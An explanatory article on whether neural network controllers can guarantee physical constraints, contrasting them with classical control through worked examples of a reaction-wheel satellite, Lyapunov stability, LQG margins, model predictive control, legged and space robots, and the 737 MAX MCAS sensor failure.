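# Neural network controllers and physical constraints: what can be guaranteed, and when to prefer classical control

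## What would it mean for a controller to violate a physical constraint?

A controller is a device or program that turns measurements of a machine into commands for its motors, valves or control surfaces. Thermostats, cruise control and autopilots all contain one. Engineers have traditionally derived controllers from equations that describe the machine, often with a proof of how the machine will behave. Researchers now also use neural networks, whose numerical settings come from training on data or in simulation. Training doesn't provide such a proof, and a common objection to neural network controllers is that they cannot be guaranteed to respect physical constraints. Whether that is true depends largely on which constraints are meant.

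### The control loop

The machine under control is called the plant, and its state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as position and velocity. Sensors measure the state, the controller computes a command, and actuators (motors, valves, thrusters) apply the command to the plant. The state then changes, and the sensors measure it again. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the companion site to a control textbook, describes this loop of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of control. The control law is the rule the controller uses to map sensor signals to actuator signals.

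InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite launched in January 2025, is a useful example because it has flown with both neural network and classical controllers. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes its control loop. Gyroscopes measure how fast the satellite is turning, software adds up those rates to track its orientation, and once a second the controller sends torque commands to three reaction wheels, which are flywheels on electric motors.

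A classical controller is a control law derived from explicit equations. InnoCube's default one is a proportional-derivative law. Slightly simplified, it reads

torque = −k_p × (orientation error) − k_d × (turning rate).

The first term pushes the body towards its target and the second damps the motion. Engineers tuned the two constants by hand in simulation. Adding a term for the accumulated past error gives PID control, one of the most common designs. Other classical controllers use optimisation. Linear-quadratic control finds the constants that minimise a quadratic cost. Model predictive control (MPC) solves a constrained optimisation problem over a short horizon, applies the first command, then solves the problem again at the next step.

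In a neural network controller, a trained network replaces the hand-derived law. A network is a formula built from layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each layer, and training adjusts the weights. InnoCube's network has three hidden layers of 64 units each. It takes 39 numbers as input, including the present and previous orientation errors, turning rates and wheel speeds. It outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, which the software multiplies by the maximum wheel torque.

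*Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models* (Lutter and Peters, 2021) distinguishes networks that select actions from networks that predict the plant's next state. Much confusion about constraints comes from mixing up these two roles. A network that predicts the next state, called a learned dynamics model, issues no commands itself, but a planner or an MPC scheme may use its predictions to choose commands, so errors in its predictions can affect the plant.

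### What training does

Training needs a single number, the loss L(θ), that measures how badly a network with weights θ is doing. Calculus gives the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and each step of gradient descent moves the weights a little way in that direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is a small step size. A computer repeats this many times over.

In supervised learning, the loss compares the network's outputs with known right answers. For a controller, these might be the commands a human pilot gave in recorded situations; for a learned dynamics model, they are the states that actually followed. In reinforcement learning, the network instead controls a plant, usually a simulated one, a reward function scores the result, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the score. Djebko and colleagues trained a first version of InnoCube's controller this way for 500 million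 simulated time steps, and gave the flight version a billion more. They randomly varied the simulated satellite's inertia by up to 15% per axis so that the network would not depend on one exact value.

Either way, training improves average performance over the situations it covers, so a controller can have a good average and still do very badly in some individual cases. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard) found that in simple reinforcement learning benchmarks, typical controllers with high average scores still produced many persistently bad trajectories.

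### Conservation laws, limits and stability

"Physical constraint" covers at least three different things, and a controller stands in a different relation to each.

Under a conservation law, a quantity such as momentum or energy stays constant in specified conditions. No controller can violate such a law, because its commands only influence which forces act on the plant, and those forces obey the laws of mechanics. A satellite controlled by a badly trained network obeys conservation of angular momentum just as one controlled by a textbook control law does.

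A prediction, however, can easily break a conservation law. Lutter and Peters warn that standard deep networks can learn dynamics that violate the principles of mechanics. In *Guaranteed Conservation of Momentum for Learning Particle-based Fluid Dynamics*, Prantl, Ummenhofer and colleagues describe the same problem in learned fluid simulators and warn of severe implications for decisions based on their output. A model may break a law even after learning it. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026), a network trained on video of a pendulum learned to encode an energy-like quantity, but that quantity drifted when the network predicted without fresh observations. When a planner relies on such a model, the plan depends on momentum or energy that does not exist, and the real plant fails to follow it.

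Physical constraints are limits such as a motor's maximum torque, the most force a robot arm should apply to a person, and an aircraft's flight envelope, which is the range of speeds, altitudes and angles in which it can fly safely. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) separates input constraints, which restrict the command, from state constraints, which restrict what the controlled system does.

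A motor cannot exceed its maximum torque. If the controller commands more, the motor saturates and delivers its maximum, so the plant no longer responds as the control law assumes. Safe contact forces and flight envelopes are not physically enforced in this way, so a bad command can push the plant past them. State constraints are also harder to respect, because the state depends on everything that came before. A car at 30 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 70 metres ahead and the brakes are not yet on, a collision is already unavoidable, even though every command so far was within the limits of the engine and brakes.

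**Stability.** Stability means roughly that the system's state stays close to the desired state or converges to it. It depends on the whole feedback loop, so checking a single command, or the controller alone, cannot establish it. Feedback can even destabilize a plant that is stable on its own.

Stein (2003) explains why limits and stability interact. A plant that diverges when left alone might follow the equation dx/dt = ax + u, where x is the deviation from the desired state, a is positive, and the command u cannot exceed u_max in size. Once x is larger than u_max/a, dx/dt is positive whatever the command, so x grows without bound. With bounded actuators, *any* controller for such a plant can therefore stabilise it only within some region. Stein's example is the JAS-39 Gripen, a fighter that crashed on landing in February 1989 during one of its first test flights. The official conclusions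 were not yet available when Stein described the case, but press reports cited no hardware fault and attributed the crash to unstable behaviour of the control laws once the control surfaces reached their maximum rate of movement. Those were classical control laws, so such failures are not unique to neural networks.

### A satellite with one reaction wheel

A satellite turning about a single axis shows all of this in a few lines of arithmetic. The satellite carries a reaction wheel on the same axis. When the motor speeds the wheel up one way, the body turns the other way. The total angular momentum is

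H = Jω + h,

where J is the body's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in rotation), ω is its turning rate, and h is the angular momentum stored in the wheel. The motor's torque is internal. It moves momentum between wheel and body and leaves H unchanged. Only a torque from outside, from a thruster or the Earth's magnetic field for example, can change H.

Suppose J is 10 kg m² and the wheel can store at most 0.5 N m s in either direction. The body starts at rest with the wheel unloaded, so H = 0 and ω = −h/10. So the body can turn at no more than 0.05 rad/s, about 2.9° per second.

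Now suppose a neural network controller commands a turning rate of 0.1 rad/s. That would require the wheel to hold −1.0 N m s, twice its capacity. With a motor torque of 0.05 N m, the body accelerates at 0.005 rad/s². After ten seconds it is turning at 0.05 rad/s and the wheel has saturated at −0.5 N m s, so the body gets no faster. H stayed at zero throughout, so momentum was conserved, but the body could not reach the commanded rate. Leaving aside the time to speed up and slow down, a 90° turn takes about 31 seconds instead of the 16 it would have taken at the commanded rate.

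A learned dynamics model could go wrong differently, by predicting motion that violates conservation of angular momentum. If it predicts a body rate of 0.1 rad/s with the wheel at its limit of −0.5 N m s, then H has gone from 0 to 0.5 N m s with no outside torque. The violation occurs only inside the computer, but a planner that relied on the model would schedule the 16-second turn.

The limit also depends on the state. If the body starts at rest with the wheel holding +0.3 N m s, H = 0.3 N m s and the body can reach +0.08 rad/s in one direction but only −0.02 rad/s in the other. A fixed cap of 0.05 rad/s on the commanded rate would exclude achievable rates in the positive direction and allow unachievable ones in the negative direction.

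Outside torque eventually makes the control loop fail. A steady 0.0001 N m over 1,000 seconds adds 0.1 N m s of angular momentum. A wheel already at its momentum limit in that direction cannot absorb any of it, so a body that was holding still ends up rotating at 0.01 rad/s. A primer from NASA (2020) therefore lists reaction wheels as requiring some other form of momentum control. InnoCube uses magnetorquers for this, which are coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field.

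The same balance can be applied to InnoCube's published figures. Each wheel can store up to 0.03 N m s of angular momentum, enough to spin the satellite from rest to about 40° per second around either of two axes and about 175° per second around the third, where its inertia is much smaller. The operators wanted to keep rotation to 20° per second or less, since fast spinning strains the antenna rods and degrades communication, so they had the software clip the wheel speeds at 1,500 rpm for two wheels and 700 rpm for the third. If the satellite starts at rest with unloaded wheels, the clip alone holds it to about 12° per second around the first two axes, within the limit whatever the network outputs, but allows about 24° per second around the third, slightly over the limit.

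### Hard and soft constraints

Djebko and colleagues took two further measures against fast spinning. During the final training, they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a turning rate went above 10° per second, and the penalty grew with the square of the excess. In orbit, an independent monitor switched the controller off if any rate exceeded 20° per second.

The penalty is a soft constraint, meaning that training encourages the condition but outputs may still violate it. The clip on wheel speed is a hard constraint, a condition that every output meets by construction or by proof, under stated assumptions. Those assumptions can fail in practice, as when InnoCube's measured wheel speeds sometimes jumped by more than 150 rpm although the actual speed had not. The monitor acts only after a rate has crossed 20° per second, so it can shorten an excursion but not prevent one, and it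 fits neither category.

Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints formally by how strictly c(x, u, w) ≤ 0 must hold, where x is the state, u the command and w the disturbance. A hard constraint must hold at every time step. A common kind of soft constraint lets c exceed zero by some slack ε but penalizes the slack. They place probabilistic constraints, which must hold with at least a stated probability p, between these two.

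A controller that rarely breaks a limit at any single step can still be likely to break it during a full experiment. Suppose a controller respects a limit with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent. InnoCube's experiments lasted up to 15 minutes at one command per second, which makes 900 steps. The probability of respecting the limit at all 900 steps is 0.999 to the power 900, or about 0.41, so the controller would more likely than not break it at least once. Real errors are rarely independent, so the true probability could be higher or lower, and the failure rate per step is not enough to determine it.

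The same distinction applies to learned dynamics models. Prantl and colleagues note that a training penalty for lost momentum would have to compete with the other terms of the loss, and they instead build conservation into the network's structure. In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026), a penalty on energy errors delayed a model's drift but did not bound it. Some methods described as "hard" do not strictly enforce their constraints either. *ShardNet* (2026) points out that some networks designed for general nonlinear constraints rely on repeated projection, which is only guaranteed to converge to within a tolerance, and violations can still occur.

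The objection to neural network controllers has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker claim is that training alone only lowers the probability of violations. The Society of Petroleum Engineers article *Hamiltonian Neural Networks Show Benefits Over Regular Neural Networks* makes a version of this claim about conservation laws, saying that even after millions of examples, networks only "gradually improve their approximations". The stronger claim is that networks cannot guarantee constraints at all.

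The stronger claim is false for input constraints. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller with saturation built into its design, so that no setting of the weights can produce a command outside the permitted range. This guarantee is easy to provide, though, because it only requires clipping a number. The stronger claim is somewhat plausible for state constraints, stability and the predictions of learned models, where classical control has the proofs that a network would need to match.

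## Where do the guarantees of classical control come from, and what do they assume?

A classical guarantee starts from equations for the plant and the control law. Substituting the control law into the plant's equations gives a closed-loop system, and we can then prove properties of every path that system can take without simulating any of them. For the one-axis satellite in the previous section, the proof takes only a few lines.

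### A stability proof for the satellite

Let θ be the angle between the satellite and its target, and ω its turning rate. The body obeys

dθ/dt = ω and J dω/dt = u,

where u is the torque that the wheel's motor applies to the body. The controller is the proportional-derivative law u = −kθ − dω, with k and d both positive.

To prove stability, we look for a Lyapunov function: an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases. A natural candidate is

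V = ½Jω² + ½kθ².

The first term is the body's kinetic energy. The second is the energy that a spring of stiffness k would store. The satellite contains no spring, but the −kθ term in the control law produces the same torque as one. Differentiating V and substituting the plant's equations gives

dV/dt = Jω(dω/dt) + kθ(dθ/dt)
= ω(−kθ − dω) + kθω
= −dω².

So V falls whenever the body is turning, and it can never rise. This already bounds the motion, so a satellite that starts from rest 30° off target will never be more than 30° off.

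It doesn't yet show that the satellite reaches the target, because dV/dt is also zero when the satellite is momentarily at rest somewhere else. But the satellite can't stay there. When it is at rest with θ ≠ 0, the nonzero torque −kθ starts it turning, and V falls again. So ω can remain zero only at the target. A theorem called LaSalle's invariance principle then implies that every trajectory converges to the target.

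With J = 10 kg m², k = 0.4 N m per radian and d = 4 N m s per radian, the loop is critically damped, meaning d is just large enough to prevent overshoot when the system starts from rest. The error then shrinks as (1 + 0.2t)e^(−0.2t), so a 30° error falls to about 1.2° in 25 seconds.

The proof never used the value of J, so it holds for any positive inertia. It also holds for any starting angle and rate. If the engineers have the inertia wrong by a factor of two, the satellite may overshoot, but it still settles. InnoCube's developers varied the inertia during training, which gave them evidence that their controller tolerates such errors, but not a proof.

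### Delay and saturation

The proof does use the assumption that the torque at each instant depends on θ and ω at that same instant. Real sensors and computers take time. Suppose the torque depends on measurements that are τ seconds old. At the edge of instability, the satellite swings back and forth at a constant amplitude with some frequency w. The torque from the control law then has exactly the size needed to sustain the swing:

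√(k² + d²w²) = Jw².

This gives w ≈ 0.41 rad/s, or one swing every 15 seconds. At that frequency the damping term makes the torque lead that of a pure spring by arctan(dw/k), about 76° or 1.33 radians. Control engineers call this lead the phase margin. A delay of 1.33/0.41 ≈ 3.2 seconds cancels this lead. With any longer delay, the torque pushes along with the swing and the oscillation grows.

A loop that runs once a second, as InnoCube's does, would be well within that limit. A more aggressive law, with k and d both raised to 40, makes the satellite respond ten times faster but tolerates only about 0.32 seconds of delay. The Lyapunov proof applies equally to both laws because delay doesn't appear in it.

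The proof also assumes that the wheel can supply whatever the law commands. In a turn from rest, the turning rate peaks after five seconds at 0.2θ₀/e, where θ₀ is the starting error in radians and e ≈ 2.718. The wheel in the earlier example can't spin the body faster than 0.05 rad/s, so it can't reach the required peak in any turn of more than about 39°. For a 90° turn, the equations predict a peak of 0.116 rad/s, but the wheel saturates after about a second, and the satellite takes roughly 45 seconds to come within a degree of its target instead of the predicted 33.

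The satellite still settles in this case, but not at the predicted time. While the wheel is saturated, it adds no kinetic energy and the angle keeps shrinking, so V keeps falling. Stability fails only once outside torques have pushed the total angular momentum beyond the wheel's capacity, as in the earlier example.

These figures assume a motor with unlimited torque. The 0.05 N m motor from the earlier example would saturate for any starting error above about 7°. With the torque clipped, V can temporarily rise, so the proof above no longer works, but a different Lyapunov function repairs it. Write s(y) for y clipped to the motor's limits and S(y) for the integral of s from 0 to y. Then

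W = S(kθ + dω) + ½kJω²

has the derivative −(d/J)·s(kθ + dω)², which is never positive, and the satellite again converges from every starting state. This works because the satellite doesn't diverge when left alone. For a plant that does, like the fighter in Stein's example, no Lyapunov function can prove convergence from every state, because it isn't true.

### Optimal controllers with no margin

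Every model is slightly wrong, so engineers want to know how wrong it can be before the loop becomes unstable. Two measures of this are the phase margin and the gain margin. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the actuator's effect can differ from the model while the loop stays stable.

A general theorem gives stability margins for linear-quadratic regulators (LQR). For the standard LQR problem, the loop at each input stays stable if the actuator's effect is anywhere from half its modelled value to arbitrarily large, and it has a phase margin of at least 60°. The satellite's control law is an LQR because it minimises the integral of 0.16θ² + 8ω² + u². In *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), a competing nonlinear design had margins just as large on the aircraft model studied, but the theorem guarantees the LQR margins at every flight condition that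 a production design has to cover.

LQR needs the whole state, but sensors often measure only part of it. The standard remedy is a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by running a model of the plant alongside the real one and correcting it with the measurements. Combining LQR with a Kalman filter gives an LQG regulator (the G stands for Gaussian, after the assumed noise). *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this combination has no guaranteed margins, even though each half is optimal.

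The paper consists of a counterexample. Doyle takes an unstable plant with two state variables and multiplies its input by a factor m. The Kalman filter's model assumes m = 1. Working through the closed loop shows that stability requires

m < 1 + 1/(ab), with a = 2 + √(4 + q) and b = 2 + √(4 + σ),

where q is the weight the designer puts on state errors and σ is the assumed intensity of the disturbances. With q = σ = 1, an actuator 5.6% stronger than modelled is enough to destabilise the loop. With q = σ = 10,000, an error of 0.01% is enough. The margin can be made as small as one likes, and Doyle notes that plants which are stable on their own can have the same problem. For a discrete-time version of the example, *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a gain margin from 0.9802 to 1.0007 and a phase margin of 0.07°.

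The LQG controller in these examples is optimal, and its loop is stable if the model is exact, but it would be useless on hardware. Doyle advised checking the margins of each design individually, and that is still necessary. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), a study of control loops for the LIGO observatory, every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. Adding a worst-case bound (an H∞ constraint) to the optimisation made the controllers more robust but slightly less optimal.

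### Limits as constraints: model predictive control

Neither the proportional-derivative law nor LQR has any representation of a limit. Engineers choose the constants, then check separately whether the resulting commands stay in range. MPC includes the limits in the problem it solves. At each step it measures the state and looks for a sequence of N commands that minimises a cost, subject to

- x₀ = the measured state
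- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), the plant's model
- xᵢ ∈ X and uᵢ ∈ U, the limits on states and commands
- x_N ∈ X_N, a condition on where the plan ends.

If the satellite's wheel starts unloaded, its limits become |ω| ≤ 0.05 and |u| ≤ 0.05, and any plan the solver returns for a 90° turn already accounts for them.

Finding a solution at one time step doesn't guarantee that the MPC controller will find one at a later step. Suppose the earlier car, which is travelling at 30 m/s and needs 75 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², has a controller that looks one second ahead. Even under full braking the car covers 27 metres in that second, so as long as the obstacle is further away than that, the solver can find a plan that breaks no constraint. Nothing in the problem makes the car brake at 75 metres. If it is still travelling at 30 m/s when the obstacle is 26 metres away, the problem has no solution, and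 a collision has been unavoidable since the distance fell below 75 metres.

Recursive feasibility rules this out. It means that if the problem has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step. Engineers usually ensure this by constraining where the plan ends. For the car, v²/12 must be no more than the remaining distance at the end of the horizon, so that the car could still stop. A car that meets this condition can keep meeting it by braking, so the set of states that satisfy it is called control-invariant. Recursive feasibility follows because dropping the command just applied from the current plan and adding one more braking command at the end gives a plan that meets every constraint at the next step.

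This argument assumes that the next state is the one the model predicted. If the road is wet and the brakes can only slow the car at 5 m/s², the car needs 90 metres to stop and the proof no longer applies. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) gives a simulated example in which adding the right terminal set fixes a loss of feasibility, but even there a slight change in the initial state can make the problem infeasible again. Robust versions of MPC tighten the constraints to leave room for disturbances up to an assumed size.

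Robots pose a further problem, because nobody knows how to compute large control-invariant sets exactly for most nonlinear plants. The states in which the robot is at rest form a control-invariant set, but requiring every plan to end at rest makes the robot slow. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, point out that numerical methods for finding larger sets typically rely on function approximators such as neural networks, and that all the guarantees are lost if the result isn't exactly invariant. A conservative approximation doesn't avoid this, because a subset of the largest invariant set need not be invariant. A common workaround is a soft constraint, which penalises violations of the terminal condition heavily rather than forbidding them. Lunardi and colleagues instead prove safety under weaker conditions, in which the state may leave the set for a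 limited number of steps, and include a manoeuvre for aborting safely. In simulations of a six-joint arm, their controllers violated constraints less often than existing methods. So some of the most capable "classical" controllers for robots already contain a learned component, and their guarantees depend on what can be proved about it.

### When the solver is late

Recursive feasibility guarantees that a solution exists, but the computer still has to find it before the next command is due. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation tests of a driving controller that replans ten times a second and limits the solver to 90 milliseconds. The median solve took 28 milliseconds and the longest took 104, slightly more than the 100-millisecond control period. When time runs out, the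 controller runs the solver's best attempt so far through the vehicle model before executing it. In 0.58% of cases, it had to fall back on a command computed without a successful solve. Collision avoidance is a soft constraint with a large penalty, and only the bounds on acceleration, steering and speed are hard. The paper states explicitly that this isn't "a hard-real-time or formally safe controller".

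A controller can miss its deadline even when its solver is fast. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026) reports experiments on a camera-style pointing mount in which every solve succeeded and the proposed controller's solves took at most 2.8 milliseconds of the 10 available. But 100 of that controller's 12,588 control cycles overran, the longest taking 44 milliseconds, because the cycle also included reading sensors, running a prediction network and sending messages.

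When the controller has no new plan, it can follow the rest of the previous one, which is the plan that the recursive feasibility proof relies on. Numerow, Zanelli and colleagues (2024) use this for miniature race cars in *Inherently robust suboptimal MPC for autonomous racing with anytime feasible SQP*. If the solver fails, the controller shifts the old plan forward by one step and adds a final command from a precomputed lap of the track. They prove that the problem remains feasible after up to M failures in a row if disturbances are small enough. Their solver also keeps every intermediate result feasible, so it can stop at any point and still return a usable plan.

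*Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems* (2024) goes further with a controller that stores the last valid trajectory and an LQR law for tracking it. The constraints provably hold even if the solver never succeeds again, although performance suffers because the plant is then following an increasingly outdated plan. The proof also requires a valid trajectory at the start, so it doesn't cover a controller switched on in a state where none exists.

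### Momentum as an equation

For some robots the conservation laws themselves become part of the control problem. A walking robot's motors can only push its links against each other. To change the robot's total momentum, it needs forces from outside. Wensing, Posa and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots*, write this as two equations for the centroidal momentum, which is the momentum of the whole robot taken about its centre of mass:

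dl/dt = Mg + Σ fᵢ
dk/dt = Σ (pᵢ − c) × fᵢ.

Here l is the linear momentum, k is the angular momentum about the centre of mass c, M is the total mass, g is gravity, and fᵢ is the contact force at point pᵢ. Joint torques don't appear because they affect momentum only through the contact forces they produce. Those forces are also limited, because feet can't pull on the ground and slip if the sideways force is too large.

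A typical whole-body controller solves a small optimisation problem every 1 to 10 milliseconds to find the joint accelerations, joint torques and contact forces. The constraints are the friction limits and the equations of motion, which include the momentum equations. In any motion the controller selects, gravity and the contact forces therefore account for every change in momentum, at least according to its model.

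When the robot jumps or runs, there are moments with no contact at all. The sums vanish, l changes only through gravity, and k is constant. The torso can still rotate, however. Sovukluk, Schuller and colleagues (2025), in *Realtime Limb Trajectory Optimization for Humanoid Running Through Centroidal Angular Momentum Dynamics*, rearrange the definition of k to give the torso's turning rate directly:

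ω_body = A_ω⁻¹(k − A_j v_j),

where v_j contains the joint velocities, and the matrices A_ω and A_j depend on the robot's posture. They prove that A_ω is always invertible, so once the robot has left the ground, the limb movements completely determine how the torso rotates. A bad leg swing leaves the robot landing at a steep tilt, and it then falls even if its centre of mass followed the planned path perfectly. Their planner chooses limb movements that bring the torso upright at touchdown, and they tested it in simulation on two humanoid models. *Humanoid Robot Acrobatics Utilizing Complete Articulated Rigid Body Dynamics* (2025) uses the same equation to control somersaults: pulling the limbs in halves the inertia, say, and the rotation rate doubles.

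Free-floating space robots are always in this situation. When a satellite moves its arm, the body turns the other way. Suppose the satellite from before, with an inertia of 10 kg m², has an arm with an inertia of 2 kg m² about the same axis. If both start at rest and the arm's joint turns by 60°, the body turns back by 10° and the arm turns only 50° from its starting direction. A controller designed for an arm bolted to the floor would miss by 10°.

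Umetani and Yoshida (1989), in *Resolved Motion Rate Control of Space Manipulators with Generalized Jacobian Matrix*, solved the general problem. A Jacobian is the matrix that converts joint velocities into the velocity of the arm's tip. On a free-floating satellite, the tip's velocity depends on the body's rotation as well:

v_tip = J_S ω_S + J_M v_j,

where ω_S is the body's turning rate. If the system starts at rest, conservation of angular momentum adds I_S ω_S + I_M v_j = 0. Using this to eliminate ω_S gives

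v_tip = (J_M − J_S I_S⁻¹ I_M) v_j.

The matrix in brackets is the generalised Jacobian. Its inverse, where one exists, gives the joint velocities that move the tip as desired, accounting for the satellite's recoil. As the satellite becomes much heavier than the arm, the recoil correction shrinks toward zero and the formula approaches the one for ground-based arms.

The same equation lets the arm steer the satellite. Conservation of angular momentum constrains velocities but doesn't tie each arm posture to a single body orientation, so an arm that moves out along one path and back along another can return to its original posture and leave the satellite pointing in a new direction. Bhundiya, Soval and Albee (2026), in *More than a Manipulator*, gave an optimiser the momentum equations, joint limits and collision constraints, and it found arm movements that turn a simulated satellite by up to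 90° without propellant.

All of these methods depend on the numbers in the equations. Umetani and Yoshida assume rigid bodies, no outside forces or torques, and a known position and orientation throughout. If a 40 kg humanoid picks up a 5 kg box that its model doesn't include, the controller may arrange contact forces that support only 40 kg, and the robot and box begin to sink at about 1.1 m/s². The solution satisfies the momentum equation exactly, but the equation uses the wrong mass M. *Adaptive Whole-Body MPC with Optimal Posture Planning for Humanoid Robots* (2026) addresses unknown payloads.

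### A false measurement

Every proof so far has also assumed that the measured state is the real one. Suppose the satellite's angle sensor sticks at 0.2 radians while its gyroscope keeps working. The control law becomes u = −0.08 − 4ω, and the satellite's turning rate settles at −0.02 rad/s. The satellite then rotates past its target indefinitely at just over 1° per second, even though the control law provably converges when the measurements are correct.

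A failure of this kind contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The plane's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an explicitly programmed function with no neural network, pushed the nose down automatically in some conditions. According to Fortune (2020), its purpose was to make the plane feel the same to pilots as earlier 737s. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor failed, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The causes that congressional investigators identified include poor technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management, and weak oversight by the regulator (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020).

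The assumption that pilots could in effect serve as the backup was also doubtful. CBS News reports that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation, and judged the condition "catastrophic". During development, a Boeing employee also questioned the use of a single sensor. Before the plane could return to service, the Federal Aviation Administration required MCAS to use data from two sensors, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

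A proof that MCAS's commands followed correctly from its inputs wouldn't have prevented either crash, because the input was false. A classical guarantee is a theorem about a model, and it applies to the plant only as far as the model's assumptions about delays, limits, masses and sensors hold there. Wensing and colleagues say likewise that any certificate for a legged robot is "only as good as the models" behind it. That is still much more than training provides. But the Lyapunov argument doesn't require u to be a short formula. The satellite's proof was easy because two terms cancelled, and for a network with thousands of weights someone has to prove the same inequality another way.

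## Why can training only make violations rarer?

The loss that training minimises is an average over a finite number of samples. If training visits N states and ℓ scores the network at one of them, the loss is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, θ).

Suppose N is a million and the network breaks a limit at ten of those states, with a penalty of 1 each time. These violations together add 0.00001 to the loss. The same weights set the command at every state, so an adjustment that fixes the ten violations also changes the commands at the other 999,990 states. If it raises the average loss at those other states by more than 0.00001, gradient descent will leave the violations in place.

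### What a penalty leaves behind

A single command is enough to show the trade. Suppose the task alone would be best served by u = 2, but the limit is u ≤ 1. Training with a squared penalty of weight λ means minimising

(u − 2)² + λ·max(0, u − 1)².

Above the limit, the derivative is 2(u − 2) + 2λ(u − 1), which is zero at

u = (2 + λ)/(1 + λ) = 1 + 1/(1 + λ).

The optimum exceeds the limit by 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.1 at λ = 9 and 0.01 at λ = 99. No finite weight brings the excess to zero. At u = 1 the penalty has zero slope while the task term has a slope of −2, so going slightly over the limit always lowers the total loss. More training wouldn't remove the excess, because the exact optimum itself is over the limit.

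A very large λ makes the problem harder to solve. Above the limit, gradient descent on this example diverges once the step size exceeds 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 99, the largest workable step is a hundredth of what it would be with no penalty. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a small drone to avoid obstacles using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with penalties for collisions and near misses. The learned policy sacrificed safety for a higher return, and when they increased the penalties, training became unstable. For a humanoid robot learning to squat, a penalty with the right weight worked about as well as their own method, but that weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

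One remedy is to start the penalty below the limit. If the penalty in the example starts at 0.9 instead of 1, any weight above 10 puts the optimum below 1. Starting early also lets the penalty influence training before a violation happens. For this reason, *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses a penalty that starts to rise at 70% of the limit.

Another remedy is to drop the square:

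(u − 2)² + κ·max(0, u − 1).

This penalty has slope κ as soon as u passes 1. If κ is at least 2, the penalty outweighs the task term and the optimum is exactly u = 1. Such a penalty is called exact. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on training legged robots, uses a penalty of this form for joint limits, proportional to how far each joint goes past a "soft" limit.

The threshold of 2 is the problem's Lagrange multiplier, which measures how fast the task cost would fall as the limit is relaxed. It is usually unknown beforehand, so many algorithms learn it by raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it when the constraint is met with some margin. If the multiplier in the example starts at zero and grows by the current excess after each round, the command goes 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. Every round breaks the limit, although the excess halves each time.

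Training can in principle solve a constrained problem exactly, but that problem includes only the sampled states. Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025) make this point in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* about methods that run a full constrained solver inside the training loop. The solver is typically absent once the network is in use, and the network may not have learned to satisfy the constraint perfectly without it.

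### Between and beyond the samples

Suppose the state is a single number x and a network with three hidden units computes

u(x) = 0.5 + a·[r(x) − 2r(x − 0.5) + r(x − 1)], where r(y) = max(0, y).

The bracket is a triangular bump. It is zero at x = 0, at x = 1 and everywhere outside that interval, and it reaches 0.5 at x = 0.5. Suppose training samples only x = 0 and x = 1, and the right command at both is 0.5. The network gets both right whatever a is, so the gradient with respect to a is zero and gradient descent doesn't change a. If a is 4, the network commands 2.5 at x = 0.5, over a limit of 1. An exact penalty doesn't help, because the command is within the limit at both samples.

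More samples would narrow the gap in this example, but InnoCube's network has 39 inputs, so a grid with ten values for each would have 10³⁹ points. A proven bound on how steeply the output can change would also limit how far it can move between samples, but ordinary training doesn't supply one.

Training constrains the network even less outside the range of the samples. A network built from units like r is piecewise linear, so its output continues in a straight line past the last bend. Unless that line is flat, it eventually crosses any limit. Clipping keeps the command within its limits, but a clipped command can still drive the plant into a forbidden state.

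The universal approximation theorem states that a large enough network can match any continuous function to any desired accuracy. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAffNet* that this guarantees nothing about constraints. A network within 0.01 of an ideal controller can exceed a limit by 0.01 wherever the ideal controller is exactly at that limit. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

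*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a learned dynamics model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model's developers released a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking, in which the robot never falls. Singh trained controllers inside versions of the model and then ran them in a separate physics simulator. Every model that Singh trained from scratch produced controllers that fell or stood still. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model on new data. All 18 predicted better than the original both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced failing controllers. Average accuracy on recorded walking evidently isn't a good measure of what happens when a new controller takes the robot outside the recorded data. The audit covers one robot on flat ground, with no hardware tests.

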